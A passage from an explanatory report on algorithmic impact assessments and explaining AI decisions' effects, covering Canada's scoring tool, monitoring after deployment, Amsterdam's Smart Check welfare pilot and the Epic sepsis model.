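With one fewer mitigation point, the department would have 61 out of 77, or 79.2%, and could deduct nothing. Its score would stay at 96, or 56.8%, which is Level III. The level determines the safeguards the department must adopt, such as the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement in decisions. A single point, perhaps for publishing a document, could therefore affect how much a human official is involved in deciding a claim.

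The deduction also is not tied to any particular harm. The agency in this example could earn most of its mitigation points with audit trails, privacy measures and data quality tests, and still stop people's money for three weeks. It could even qualify without any consultation, since the other measures are worth up to 67 points and the threshold is 62.

The raw score has a similar weakness. Only 52 of the 169 points are for impact, fewer than for data. If a department gave the worst possible answer to every impact question and scored nothing elsewhere, its system would reach 31%, a "moderate" Level II. In practice the system would score some points in other areas, but it would need about 34 of them to reach Level III. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Treasury Board weighted the questions by judging their significance relative to one another. Those judgements may well be sensible,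 but the final figure doesn't show them.

A department can also get a lower score because it doesn't know the answer to a question. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option in that case. On a question about risk, a department that has not looked into a danger therefore gets the same points as one that has looked and found nothing.

The individual questions are better than the total score. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) sets out the wording of a recent revision. Departments have to say whether they considered a process without automation, which clients will suffer the most significant negative effects, how reversible the effects are and how long they could last, and what happens to people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks. However, the questions on impact cover the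 proportion of clients the system will apply to but not their number, and none asks how likely an effect is. The ready-made answers about the consequences of not deploying the system are all drawbacks, such as higher costs or slower service, so a department that expects no harm from doing without it has to write that under "other".

A real assessment shows how much detail a total score can leave out. Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC) assessed a prototype AI assistant for staff who correct errors in federal employees' pay, many of them caused by the Phoenix payroll system. PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give a raw score of 54, a mitigation score of 37 and a current score of 46, at Level II. PSPC used an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had a maximum raw score of 126 and a maximum mitigation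 score of 46. PSPC therefore earned 80.4% of the mitigation points and cleared the threshold by less than one point, although the system would have been at Level II even if PSPC had missed it.

PSPC counted a benefit as a risk when it scored the system. It rated the effect on people's health and wellbeing as moderate, which added two points to the risk score, but explained that staff would have less repetitive work and enjoy their jobs more. It chose "little to no impact" for people's economic interests, even though the project is about whether employees get the right pay. In its explanation, PSPC noted that the prototype ran on artificial (synthetic) records. This describes the trial fairly but doesn't predict what would happen to employees if the assistant misread their cases.

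Impact assessment scores from different years are not comparable. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps recalculate employment insurance claims show a raw score of 30 and Level I. A related system has a lower raw score, 27, but a higher level, II, presumably because officials assessed it with a version of the questionnaire that had a lower maximum score. The World Privacy Forum (2024) warns that such scores can create risks when people make errors in them or misread them, especially if the documentation is poor.

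The level tells a department quickly which rules apply. For an impact explanation, the deployer should draw on the written answers instead, because a claimant who reads that the software is "Level II" learns nothing about how it might affect her rent.

### Effects on society

Effects on society are harder to forecast because they build up over many decisions and often across many deployers. Each organisation assesses its own system, so an effect may be too small to notice in any one assessment but large in total. A trial may also miss effects that appear only once a system is in wide use. It is also unclear what to measure. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* criticises HUDERIA for including effects on democracy, arguing that it is difficult to define a benchmark for the level of democracy or to quantify an AI system's effect on it.

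Suppose a local job market has ten employers, and each uses hiring software that wrongly rejects one in ten suitable applicants. If the mistakes are independent, a suitable person who applies to all ten has a one in ten billion chance of being rejected by every employer. If the employers all use the same model and it treats her application the same way each time, the chance is one in ten, and a tenth of suitable applicants are shut out of the local market. An employer assessing its own use of the software would find the same 10% error rate in both cases.

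Real labour markets lie between these extremes. Jobs differ, and human recruiters' mistakes are not independent either, because recruiters often share prejudices. But Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed mathematically in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* that employers can end up with worse hires overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method each used before.

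In its assessment, an employer can ask the supplier how many other employers in the area and the industry use the same model, and whether they all use the same settings. If the supplier refuses to say, the employer can record the refusal and tell applicants that it doesn't know.

Another case comes from the Turing workbooks, whose main setting is urban planning. Leslie and colleagues describe an automated system that makes building sites available for development. It would speed up the supply of housing but end the lengthy consultations in which residents and council staff get to know and trust each other. After several years without consultations, residents may not know whom to approach about a new road or a school closure, and the council may have lost a source of local knowledge it never saw as a benefit of consultation. An assessment of one site at a time would miss these effects, because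 losing a single consultation does little harm.

It also illustrates the conflict between consequences and principles. Somebody who judges by consequences might accept weaker ties in exchange for more homes, while somebody who values those ties as a matter of principle would refuse, however many homes were gained. The planners still have to choose between these positions when they have a forecast of the number of homes.

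Precise probabilities for effects like these would be mostly guesswork, so it is more honest to describe how an effect could come about, what would make it worse and what early signs to look for. The benefits agency could say, for example, that people entitled to benefits might stop claiming if they hear of neighbours losing payments, and that a fall in new claims from areas with many checks would be a warning sign.

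### Who should do the forecasting?

The people who build or buy a system usually work out its effects. They know how it works and where it is likely to fail, and nobody else has the same access to it. But they rarely know what happens to people after the decision. For example, a data scientist can find out that the software flags irregular earnings, but is unlikely to know, as the claimant does, that her landlord charges a fee on the third day of arrears.

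Much of the research is about helping developers work out a system's effects better. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues carried out 107 assessments with practitioners who build personalisation, recommendation and subscription systems. They argue that researchers know too little about the experience of the people who carry out assessments, and that the results are less useful because the industry has no standard approach. Wang and colleagues (2024) tested Farsight, a tool for developers who are writing prompts. It shows them news reports of past AI incidents and possible harms suggested by a language model. In a study with 42 people, those who had used Farsight were better at identifying harms on their own afterwards.

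Fewer studies directly compare who finds which harms. Buçinca and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, wrote short scenarios in which an AI system goes wrong, then asked crowd workers and a language model, GPT-3, to describe the harm that might follow. They collected 4,113 descriptions across five uses of AI. The combined list of harms was more varied than the list from either source alone.

This is a reason to use more than one source, but it does not settle who should be asked. Crowd workers are members of the public paid to do small online tasks, and most will never have been subject to the system in question. GPT-3 is also very weak by 2026 standards, so a current model might well find most of what the crowd found, but it would still draw mainly on harms that somebody has written about. If a local housing office often loses documents and nobody has written about it, a language model is unlikely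 to identify the problem, but the people who queue there will know about it.

Language models are therefore probably best for a first draft of the list, since they are cheap and quick and can produce another fifty items on request. Affected people can then correct the draft, add to it, and say which effects matter most. Otherwise, a long list can do harm by hiding the three weeks without rent among dozens of remote possibilities.

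The PSPC assessment suggests that the effects an organisation considers depend heavily on whom it asks. The department names two groups of clients, the staff who handle pay cases and the public servants with pay problems. It describes consultations with the staff, who said they spent too much time looking things up. Its answer on wellbeing is all about the staff's working day. The public servants appear mainly as people whose cases will be resolved sooner, and the wellbeing answer does not mention how a wrong recommendation might affect them.

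### Who decides what counts as an impact?

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf et al., 2021) raises a more basic objection. It distinguishes harms, which people experience, from impacts, which an organisation measures in order to deal with harms. Somebody has to decide which harms to count and how, and an organisation will tend to choose measures that it understands and can manage. It may then do well on those measures while the harms continue much as before. For example, the benefits agency could report a lower rate of needless suspensions as a success and still cause five more families to lose their homes.

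Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, raises a related worry about regulation. Only the company that makes a system knows enough to assess it properly, so any legal requirement has to leave the company a good deal of discretion. The company will use that discretion under commercial pressures, including pressure to make money and to avoid creating evidence that someone could use against it in court. A good assessment needs employees to write things like "this may discriminate against older applicants", but a cautious lawyer would advise them not to.

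Both objections are strong, and a better questionnaire will not remove them, because somebody also has to write the questionnaire. Assessments may still be useful, though, and Selbst himself thinks they are worth having. He expects them to do little at first to make companies prevent harm early, but he expects the documents to help regulators learn what companies do and why, and he thinks industry habits may improve over time.

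The usual reply to Metcalf and his co-authors is that an organisation should not draw up the list alone. Leslie and colleagues argue that involving more people, especially the most marginalised, brings in knowledge the project team lacks and can expose biases that come from the team's narrow point of view. Canada's questionnaire has separate questions on whether a department consulted the clients whom the system will affect most and those whom it will harm, with space to explain why not. *Assembling Accountability*, from the research institute Data & Society, breaks the whole assessment process into components, with "impact" and "harms and redress" as separate items, so that regulators, advocates and companies can see which parts of a proposed process are missing.

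Outsiders can also do the assessment. *Impact Matters!* (2026) describes an audit method for researchers, NGOs and public bodies that covers an AI project's effects on sustainability and the public interest. The method omits standardised scores, labels and checks on legal compliance. This makes its results harder to compare, but an assessor who does not have to award a pass has less reason to leave out awkward effects. Outside reviewers are limited by their access to information because, as Selbst points out, the company holds most of the knowledge.

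Involving the public in an assessment costs money. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), on the fundamental rights assessments that EU law requires for some AI systems, calls for extra funding and other resources so that the public can take part credibly. If participants are unpaid, an organisation will hear mostly from people with time to spare, and not from claimants who work irregular shifts.

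Even a well-funded assessment may change nothing, because the deployer usually still decides whether to act on the harms participants identify. In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025) describe a community-based assessment of a computer-vision pilot in San José, California. A front-page news story about the pilot appeared during the assessment. The questions they draw from such cases include who pays for an assessment and, most importantly, how the organisation responds to the evidence.

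In an impact explanation, the benefits agency could list both the effects it has dealt with and those that claimants raised but it chose not to act on, with its reasons. For example, it could write, "Claimants asked us to keep paying them during checks. We decided not to, because we estimated that it would cost £900,000 a year." This would be uncomfortable to publish, but claimants, journalists and members of parliament could then challenge the agency's reasoning.

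## How are effects monitored and reassessed once the system is in use?

Before launch, the benefits agency in the housing support example predicted that its software would lead to 8,000 needless payment suspensions a year and cause 58 households to lose their homes. After launch, it can count what actually happens and reassess the effects by redoing the impact assessment with the new evidence. It might then change its rules on suspending payment without changing the software.

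### Why a forecast goes out of date

The mix of people the software assesses can change. If a large local employer moves its staff onto zero-hours contracts, more claimants will have irregular earnings, and the software will wrongly flag more households even though nobody has changed it. The link between a factor and the outcome can also change, which developers call concept drift. For example, irregular earnings might stop predicting errors once the agency simplifies its form. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* describes similar ongoing changes in cancer patients, clinical practice and treatments, and recommends evaluating models regularly and replacing them when necessary.

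The way staff use the system can also change. The ICO warns that they may rely on its output too much (automation bias) or too little (automation-distrust bias). An official who trusts the risk score may let a suspension continue while she looks for an error that isn't there, and a colleague who has seen hundreds of false flags may clear claims without reading them. Training before launch will help, but both habits probably develop with use, so a short trial is unlikely to show them.

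Claimants will also change their behaviour once they hear that irregular earnings trigger checks. Some may report a steady average instead, which is itself an error, and others may not claim at all.

The system's decisions affect the data it later learns from. The agency finds errors only in the claims that the software selects for checking. If the agency retrains the software on the results, the data will include few errors from households with steady earnings, because officials rarely check their claims, and the next version may score those households even lower. In hospitals, staff change outcomes by acting on predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* discusses how clinicians' responses to predictions distort later outcomes, and recommends models that estimate what would happen to a patient under a particular treatment.

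Finally, a supplier may update the model, and test results for the old version may not hold for the new one. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where participants described difficulty keeping up with vendors' rapid releases and checking new features before use. A deployer that buys its software should therefore require the supplier to give notice of each update.

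### Accuracy and what happens to people

People can fare worse even when a model stays as accurate as before, as in the earlier example of the lender's overdraft limits. Suppose one in five of the benefits agency's flagged claims still contains an error, as the agency forecast, but a staff shortage lengthens each check from three weeks to seven. The 8,000 households whose claims are correct would then go without payment for a total of 56,000 weeks instead of 24,000, and the agency would not see this if it monitored only the software's accuracy.

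*SMART*, a documentation template for clinical AI, gives an example of a specific monitoring plan. Staff review the model every quarter, checking whether its predicted risks match what happens and how well it ranks patients in different subgroups. They must validate it again if the prevalence of the condition shifts by more than 10% or if the model's AUROC falls below 0.72. (AUROC, also written AUC, is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it. Random guessing would give 0.5.) Both triggers concern the model and its population, so patients could wait longer for treatment or have more needless tests without either trigger being met.

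Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. They drew on three workshops in 2025 and 87 papers, focusing mostly on generative AI. On functionality, workshop participants mainly wanted better methods. On large-scale impacts, some were still asking how to define an impact. The report also mentions the "streetlight effect", the tendency to search where data is easy to get. For example, a benefits agency already has its software's error rates, but it would have to ask families whether they paid their rent.

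Monitoring the model does not count as human involvement in decisions. The ICO's *What else do we need to consider?*, part of its March 2026 draft guidance, explains that someone who checks a system's statistical accuracy is not taking a significant decision about a specific person. A deployer therefore should not tell a rejected applicant that "our staff oversee the system" if staff only check a monthly accuracy figure.

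### The monitoring plan, field by field

A usable monitoring plan has eight fields for each effect. The table fills them in for two effects that the benefits agency foresaw. All the details are invented.

| Field | Needless suspensions | People who stop claiming |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Households with nothing wrong lose payment during a check, and some lose their homes | People entitled to support do not claim because they fear a check |
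| Measure | Number and length of needless suspensions, rent arrears and lost homes, for regular and irregular earners separately | New claims per 1,000 low-income households, in areas with many checks and areas with few |
| Data source | Payment records, council homelessness records, and a telephone survey of 500 suspended households | Claims records, population estimates and reports from advice charities |
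| Frequency | Counts every month, survey every six months | Every year |
| Person responsible | Director of housing support | Chief statistician |
| Reassessment trigger | More than 1,000 needless suspensions of irregular earners in a quarter (forecast: 900), or an average check longer than four weeks | Claims fall by 5% more in areas with many checks than elsewhere |
| Action | Keep paying households during checks until the agency has redone its assessment | Stop suspending payments in those areas, and interview people who did not claim |
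| How people will hear | A letter to every household suspended since launch, and a notice online | Local radio and advice charities, because people who do not claim get no letters |

The agency has to start measuring before launch, or it will have nothing to compare the results with. For each measure, it also needs a data source that covers the people who were harmed. Rao and colleagues report a workshop participant's warning that people tend to ignore automated surveys unless they are unhappy. Other people may not know that they can report a problem. A questionnaire sent to an old address would also miss families who have lost their homes, and these are the families the agency most needs to hear from.

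The person responsible should have the power to act on the result, and preferably should not be the manager whose reputation depends on the software. The agency should also fix the trigger in advance, because people who have spent years on a project can usually find a reason to wait another quarter once disappointing results come in. The trigger in the table is far enough from the forecast that chance would rarely set it off. If the true average were still 900 a quarter, random variation alone would push the count above 1,000 less than once in a thousand quarters.

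The agency should also revisit its assessment whenever it adopts a new version of the model, uses the score for a new purpose or extends it to another group of claimants, even if every monitored figure still looks normal.

A trigger achieves very little unless it leads to an action. Workshop participants told NIST that it was often unclear what people should do after detecting an anomaly. The ICO's draft suggests changing the threshold for a decision, retraining or updating the model, or adding human oversight. These are sensible, but the best action may have nothing to do with the model, as with the payments in the table.

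### How small numbers mislead

An employer compares how its hiring software treats two groups of 400 applicants. The software selects 120 people from one group (30%) and 96 from the other (24%), so the gap is 6 percentage points. Even if the software favours neither group, the two rates will differ somewhat by luck, because different people apply each time. The usual 95% margin of error for the gap is:

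1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 400 + 0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.061, or 6.1 points

The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from just below zero to about 12 points, so the employer cannot rule out chance. Halving the margin takes four times as many people, so with 1,600 applicants in each group and the same rates, it would be about 3.1 points. The plausible range would then be 2.9 to 9.1 points, and chance would no longer be a good explanation for the gap.

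An employer's review that finds no significant difference between groups may have been too small to detect one. If the true gap is 6 points, a review with 400 people in each group will miss it about half the time. With 1,600 in each group, that falls to about 3%.

Frequent reviews make this worse if each one uses only the data collected since the last. Suppose the 400 applicants in each group arrived over six months. A monthly review would cover about 67 people per group and have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so it would miss most gaps that matter. It would also raise false alarms. The company in the earlier hiring example promised to stop using its software if applicants with career breaks were less than 80% as likely as others to get an interview. Here the selection rates of 30% and 24% are exactly at that limit, so the company would have had to stop if the software had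 selected one fewer person from the second group. If both groups really had the same 27% chance of selection, the rates would still breach the limit by chance in about one month in five with 67 people per group, but in only about 3% of reviews with 400.

The employer can still check its figures every month to catch a sudden fault, such as a broken application form, but it should test for gaps on totals that build up over time. However, at this rate it would take two years to reach 1,600 people per group, and a problem that began last month would hardly show in the total. For groups that will always be too small for this approach, reading individual cases is more useful, and the ICO's draft suggests manually reviewing a sample of automated decisions for bias. Even a single case of very serious harm, such as a family made homeless by a mistaken check, is reason enough to investigate without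 waiting for statistics.

The employer's explanation should give the number of people as well as the percentages. An applicant learns more from "24% against 30%, from 400 people in each group, too few to be sure" than from a statement that the employer found no bias.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Monitoring cannot measure errors that depend on outcomes nobody observes, however much data is collected. A lender finds out whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but not whether the people it declined would have. Similarly, an employer never sees the work of the applicants it rejected. The lender can therefore calculate how often it wrongly approved someone but not how often it wrongly declined someone, which is the mistake that the recipient of an explanation most wants to know about. Rao and colleagues quote Dolin and co-authors' warning that the correct answers, or "ground truth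 labels", are often late, expensive or unavailable after deployment.

The most informative remedy is to make some of the decisions at random. An employer that interviews 40 of every 400 applicants could reserve four of those places for people picked at random from those the software rejected. If they do as well at interview as the others, the software is probably turning away good candidates. Even after ten vacancies, though, the employer would have interviewed only 40 such people, and if a quarter of them got a job offer, the margin of error on that rate would be about 13 percentage points either way.

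The benefits agency could similarly choose 1,000 of its 10,000 checks at random, to find errors that the software misses and to give the next version less one-sided data. About 920 of those 1,000 households would have correct claims, compared with an average of about 800 in every 1,000 that the software picks. The random checks could cause up to about 120 more needless suspensions a year, unless the agency kept paying people during checks. A lender that approves risky loans at random may also harm borrowers, who could end up in debt.

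Other remedies cost less but provide less information. A recruiter can read a sample of rejected applications without seeing the system's scores, which shows whether a human would have disagreed with the system but not who was right. A lender can check credit records to see whether people it declined repaid loans from other lenders, though those loans probably had different terms. A deployer can also record a model's outputs without acting on them and compare them with what happens. This works well before launch, but it stops providing information once the deployer starts to use the outputs.

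Health care has a related difficulty, because treatment can prevent the outcome that a model predicts. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, show that a model can then appear to get worse the more good it does. Suppose a model raises alerts for 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent 30 of these deteriorations. The records now show that only ten of the 100 alerts were followed by a deterioration, so the model's precision appears to be 10% instead of 40%. A hospital that looked only at the records might switch off a model that was helping 30 patients.

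Ansari and colleagues correct for this by estimating how much the model changed the outcome and adding the prevented cases back. In the example, the model prevented deterioration in 3% of all patients, and alerts went to 10% of patients, so the correction is 0.03 ÷ 0.10, or 30 percentage points. Adding this to the observed 10% gives the true 40%. To use this method, the hospital has to know that treatment prevented 30 deteriorations. That requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works and the untestable assumption that no unmeasured factor has distorted the estimate. In simulations by Ansari and colleagues, the method came close to the true values.

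They also discuss two simpler options. A hospital could withhold the model's output for some randomly chosen patients, but this becomes hard to justify once staff rely on it. It could also track patients' outcomes directly, but these might improve because of the season or a change in practice, or fail to improve because staff ignore the alerts. Tracking outcomes is still essential for an impact explanation, since patients care more about whether they recover than about whether the model was the reason. But the hospital shouldn't attribute improvements to the model without better evidence.

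### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam did much of what the previous sections recommend, and its forecast still failed. Its Smart Check model scored welfare applications to decide which ones investigators should look into. An investigation can involve requests for bank statements, a summons to city hall or a home visit, and it can delay payments. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), part of a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*, more than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city hoped the model would reduce investigations, find more errors, save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

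The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, including a person's assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city carried out data protection and human rights assessments, among others, and consulted Deloitte and the Participation Council, a 15-member body that included benefit recipients. The council persuaded the city to use fewer variables but then called on the city to drop the experiment, arguing in March 2022 that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

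The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff re-examine the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. It measured the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged. The city then reweighted the training data. Among non-Western applicants, it gave less weight to those whose applications had deserved investigation and more to those whose applications had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants. The city also tested its own caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do. The table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

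| Stage | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals | Women |
| Original model, in tests | Non-Dutch nationals, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Roughly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Dutch nationals | Women, by 22% |

The pilot ran in mid-2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was hardly better at picking the right ones. Lighthouse Reports suggests the threshold was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the threshold, but the reason the bias changed direction is less clear.

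Parents were also more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city had missed this because its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children, and monitoring can reveal gaps only between the groups that someone chooses to compare.

Whether a system appears biased also depends on the measure used. According to Lighthouse Reports, the original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, which suggests bias against non-Dutch people. But among the applicants it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the others, which suggests the opposite. The city had chosen the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Choosing in advance was wise, since otherwise the city could have picked whichever figure looked better after the pilot.

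Accounts of the results differ. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' account of performance is better documented because the city ran their tests on its own data and the journalists published the results, though the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures. Both accounts could be right about bias. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. Women would be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the gap would be 2.2 points, with a margin of error of about 3.1 points. If both rates were twice as high, the same 22% difference would produce a gap slightly larger than the margin of error.

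The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months of testing. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found a biased algorithm very hard to justify. His decision seems to have been a political judgement rather than the result of a stopping rule set in advance. It protected applicants from a model that did not work, but returned them to caseworkers whom the city's test had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on bias among its staff and has postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center.

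The public explanation of Smart Check is out of date. Its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, promised close monitoring during the pilot and a decision afterwards on whether the new method was better for residents. The entry, last edited in September 2025, now marks the model as out of use but still states that the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process and identifies cases better than staff do. It gives no results from the pilot.

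People who applied during the pilot needed a correction, and those whom the city investigated needed it most. It could have been short:

> When you applied for welfare in 2023, we used software to help decide whether to investigate you. We expected it to lead to fewer investigations and treat people more equally. It led to more investigations, and we could not show that it treated men and women, or Dutch and other nationals, equally. We have stopped using it, and our staff make this choice again. Our tests found bias in their choices too. If we investigated you and found nothing wrong, you can ask us to check whether we delayed your payments and to put right any loss.

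The offer at the end is invented, but without something like it the letter would give applicants bad news and no way to act on it. The city could send such a letter only if it had recorded which applications the model scored and flagged.

### The Epic sepsis model

Amsterdam found its problems within months, but hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the Epic sepsis model before independent researchers showed how badly it could perform. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018. It scored patients' risk every 15 minutes so that staff could act sooner.

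In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), yet it raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and about seven in eight of those did not involve sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. The model also added little to what staff already knew, identifying only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not promptly treated with antibiotics.

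Much of the disagreement with Epic came from how sepsis was defined. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but objected that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside studies of this first version found AUROCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which is quite good.

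The 2021 figures no longer apply to hospitals that have changed models. In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems after each had switched. They kept the old model running in the background to compare both versions on the same patients. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. False alarms were still common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis.

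The threshold score needed to catch that 60% ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's setting, or kept its old setting after an update, could miss many more patients than it expected. The model also cannot give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria before the model could give a reliable score.

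Feedback complicates even these results, because the researchers defined sepsis partly by whether clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt those orders and so appear correct, the reverse of the effect that Ansari and colleagues describe. Wong, Currey and colleagues think this probably did not matter much, because recorded sepsis rates did not change and staff had already been receiving alerts from the old version.

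A silent test, in which clinicians don't see the scores, avoids the problem. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version this way on 198,494 visits in the Mass General Brigham system. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. A hospital that changed its definition between reviews might therefore think the model had got better or worse when it hadn't. They also checked performance every week for almost six months and found no drift, though that is a short time to look for it.

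Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first. The 2026 studies did not settle whether the new model saves lives, the question that matters most to patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not set out to measure this, and they call for research on the model's effect on mortality.

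Suppose a hospital told patients in 2019, "Software checks your records every 15 minutes and warns our staff early if you may have sepsis." After a result like Michigan's, the hospital should have told current patients that the software missed about two cases in three, that most of its warnings were false alarms, and that they or their families should tell a nurse at once about symptoms such as confusion or difficulty breathing. People who had gone home well did not need a letter about software that no longer affected them. But if staff recognised a patient's sepsis late, that patient might reasonably want to know whether the software had failed to raise an alert and whether anyone had been relying on it.

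A hospital that has since moved to the second version should replace the explanation again. It could tell patients how many cases the new model detects locally, that the model may not work in the first hour, and that the hospital doesn't yet know whether it saves lives. A hospital still using the first version should say so and report its own results. If it has none, it should collect them, given the findings of the 2021 study.

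## When and in what form should affected people be told?

The ICO favours giving impact explanations before a decision because they help people judge whether to take part and anticipate the effects. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. Before it decides, the deployer can work out the possible outcomes and what each would mean for the person.
2. It can tell her in time, and she will take the information in.
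3. The information can change what she does. She may stay out of the process, or take part and prepare for the result.
4. People ought to have this kind of control over decisions about them.

So the deployer should tell her before it decides.

A deployer that has done its impact assessment will have most of the information, and few people would dispute that control is worth having. But affected people may not take the information in or be able to act on it. What they can do depends mostly on whether they are free to refuse.

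### Who can use advance notice?

A job applicant who can apply elsewhere fits the argument best. If she reads that software decides who gets an interview, she can look for an employer that works differently, or apply anyway and ask for a recruiter. Her choice is limited if she badly needs a job or other employers use the same software. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026), a survey of 1,919 US job seekers, found that 7.8% doubted the legitimacy of AI hiring but still intended to apply to employers that use it. So an employer can't treat an application as proof that the applicant accepts the software.

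Each participant also chose eight times between two hypothetical hiring systems. Participants were about 13 percentage points more likely to choose a system if it offered a human evaluation from the start. They could not reject both systems, so the results do not show how many applicants would have done so. The results do suggest that applicants value notice more when it comes with another way to be evaluated.

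The claimant in the housing support example has no other agency to go to. She could refuse only by giving up the money for her rent, so the notice does not help her decide whether to take part. (Wang and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for people who cannot go elsewhere.) But she can still prepare. Before the software scores her claim, she can check the agency's record of her earnings and correct any errors. She can ask for an official to look at her case, keep copies of her payslips in case she needs to challenge a suspension, and warn her landlord that the rent may be late.

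For some claimants, none of this will help. If a claimant's records are already correct, the agency suspends every flagged claim whatever the claimant says, and she has no savings, she learns from the notice only that she may miss the rent. It might even put her off claiming money she is entitled to. Better wording will not solve this problem because the agency would have to change what it does, for instance by continuing to pay people whose homes are at risk while it checks their claims. The agency should also avoid implying that she has a choice when she doesn't, as "By continuing, you agree to our use of AI" does on a benefits form.

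The argument fits least well when the person never applied for anything. Suppose a tax office runs software over bank and property records to choose whom to investigate, and the software flags a retired man who has not dealt with the office for years. He had no form to fill in, so there was no obvious point at which he would read a notice. The office could publish a page about the software, but he would probably never see it. If the office wrote to everyone it had flagged before it started investigating, people who were hiding income could destroy evidence.

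An explanation is most useful to him when the office first contacts him, before it decides whether he owes anything. The explanation should cover what an investigation involves, how long it usually lasts, whether anyone else will learn of it, and how to correct a wrong record. People whom the software scores but never flags gain nothing personally from being notified, though journalists and campaigners can use the public page.

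### What can a deployer explain in advance?

The ICO's *Task 6*, the chapter on building and presenting explanations, says deployers should give the relevant process-based explanations before a decision is made, and the outcome-based ones if they can. The ICO expects deployers to be able to give outcome-based explanations in advance for the responsibility, impact and data types. The outcome-based parts of the rationale, fairness, and safety and performance explanations usually have to wait until after the decision. The chapter's checklist is stricter, with an item stating that deployers have provided the process-based and relevant outcome-based explanation for each type "in advance of making a decision". Taken literally, this is impossible, because nobody can give the reasons for a decision that nobody has made.

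*Task 6* describes the early outcome-based part of an impact explanation as an account of how the deployer assessed the model's potential impact, but that is information about process. It would be more useful to tell the recipient the possible outcomes, their consequences, and how common each one is. The deployer can't yet tell her which outcome she will get or what she could have done to change it.

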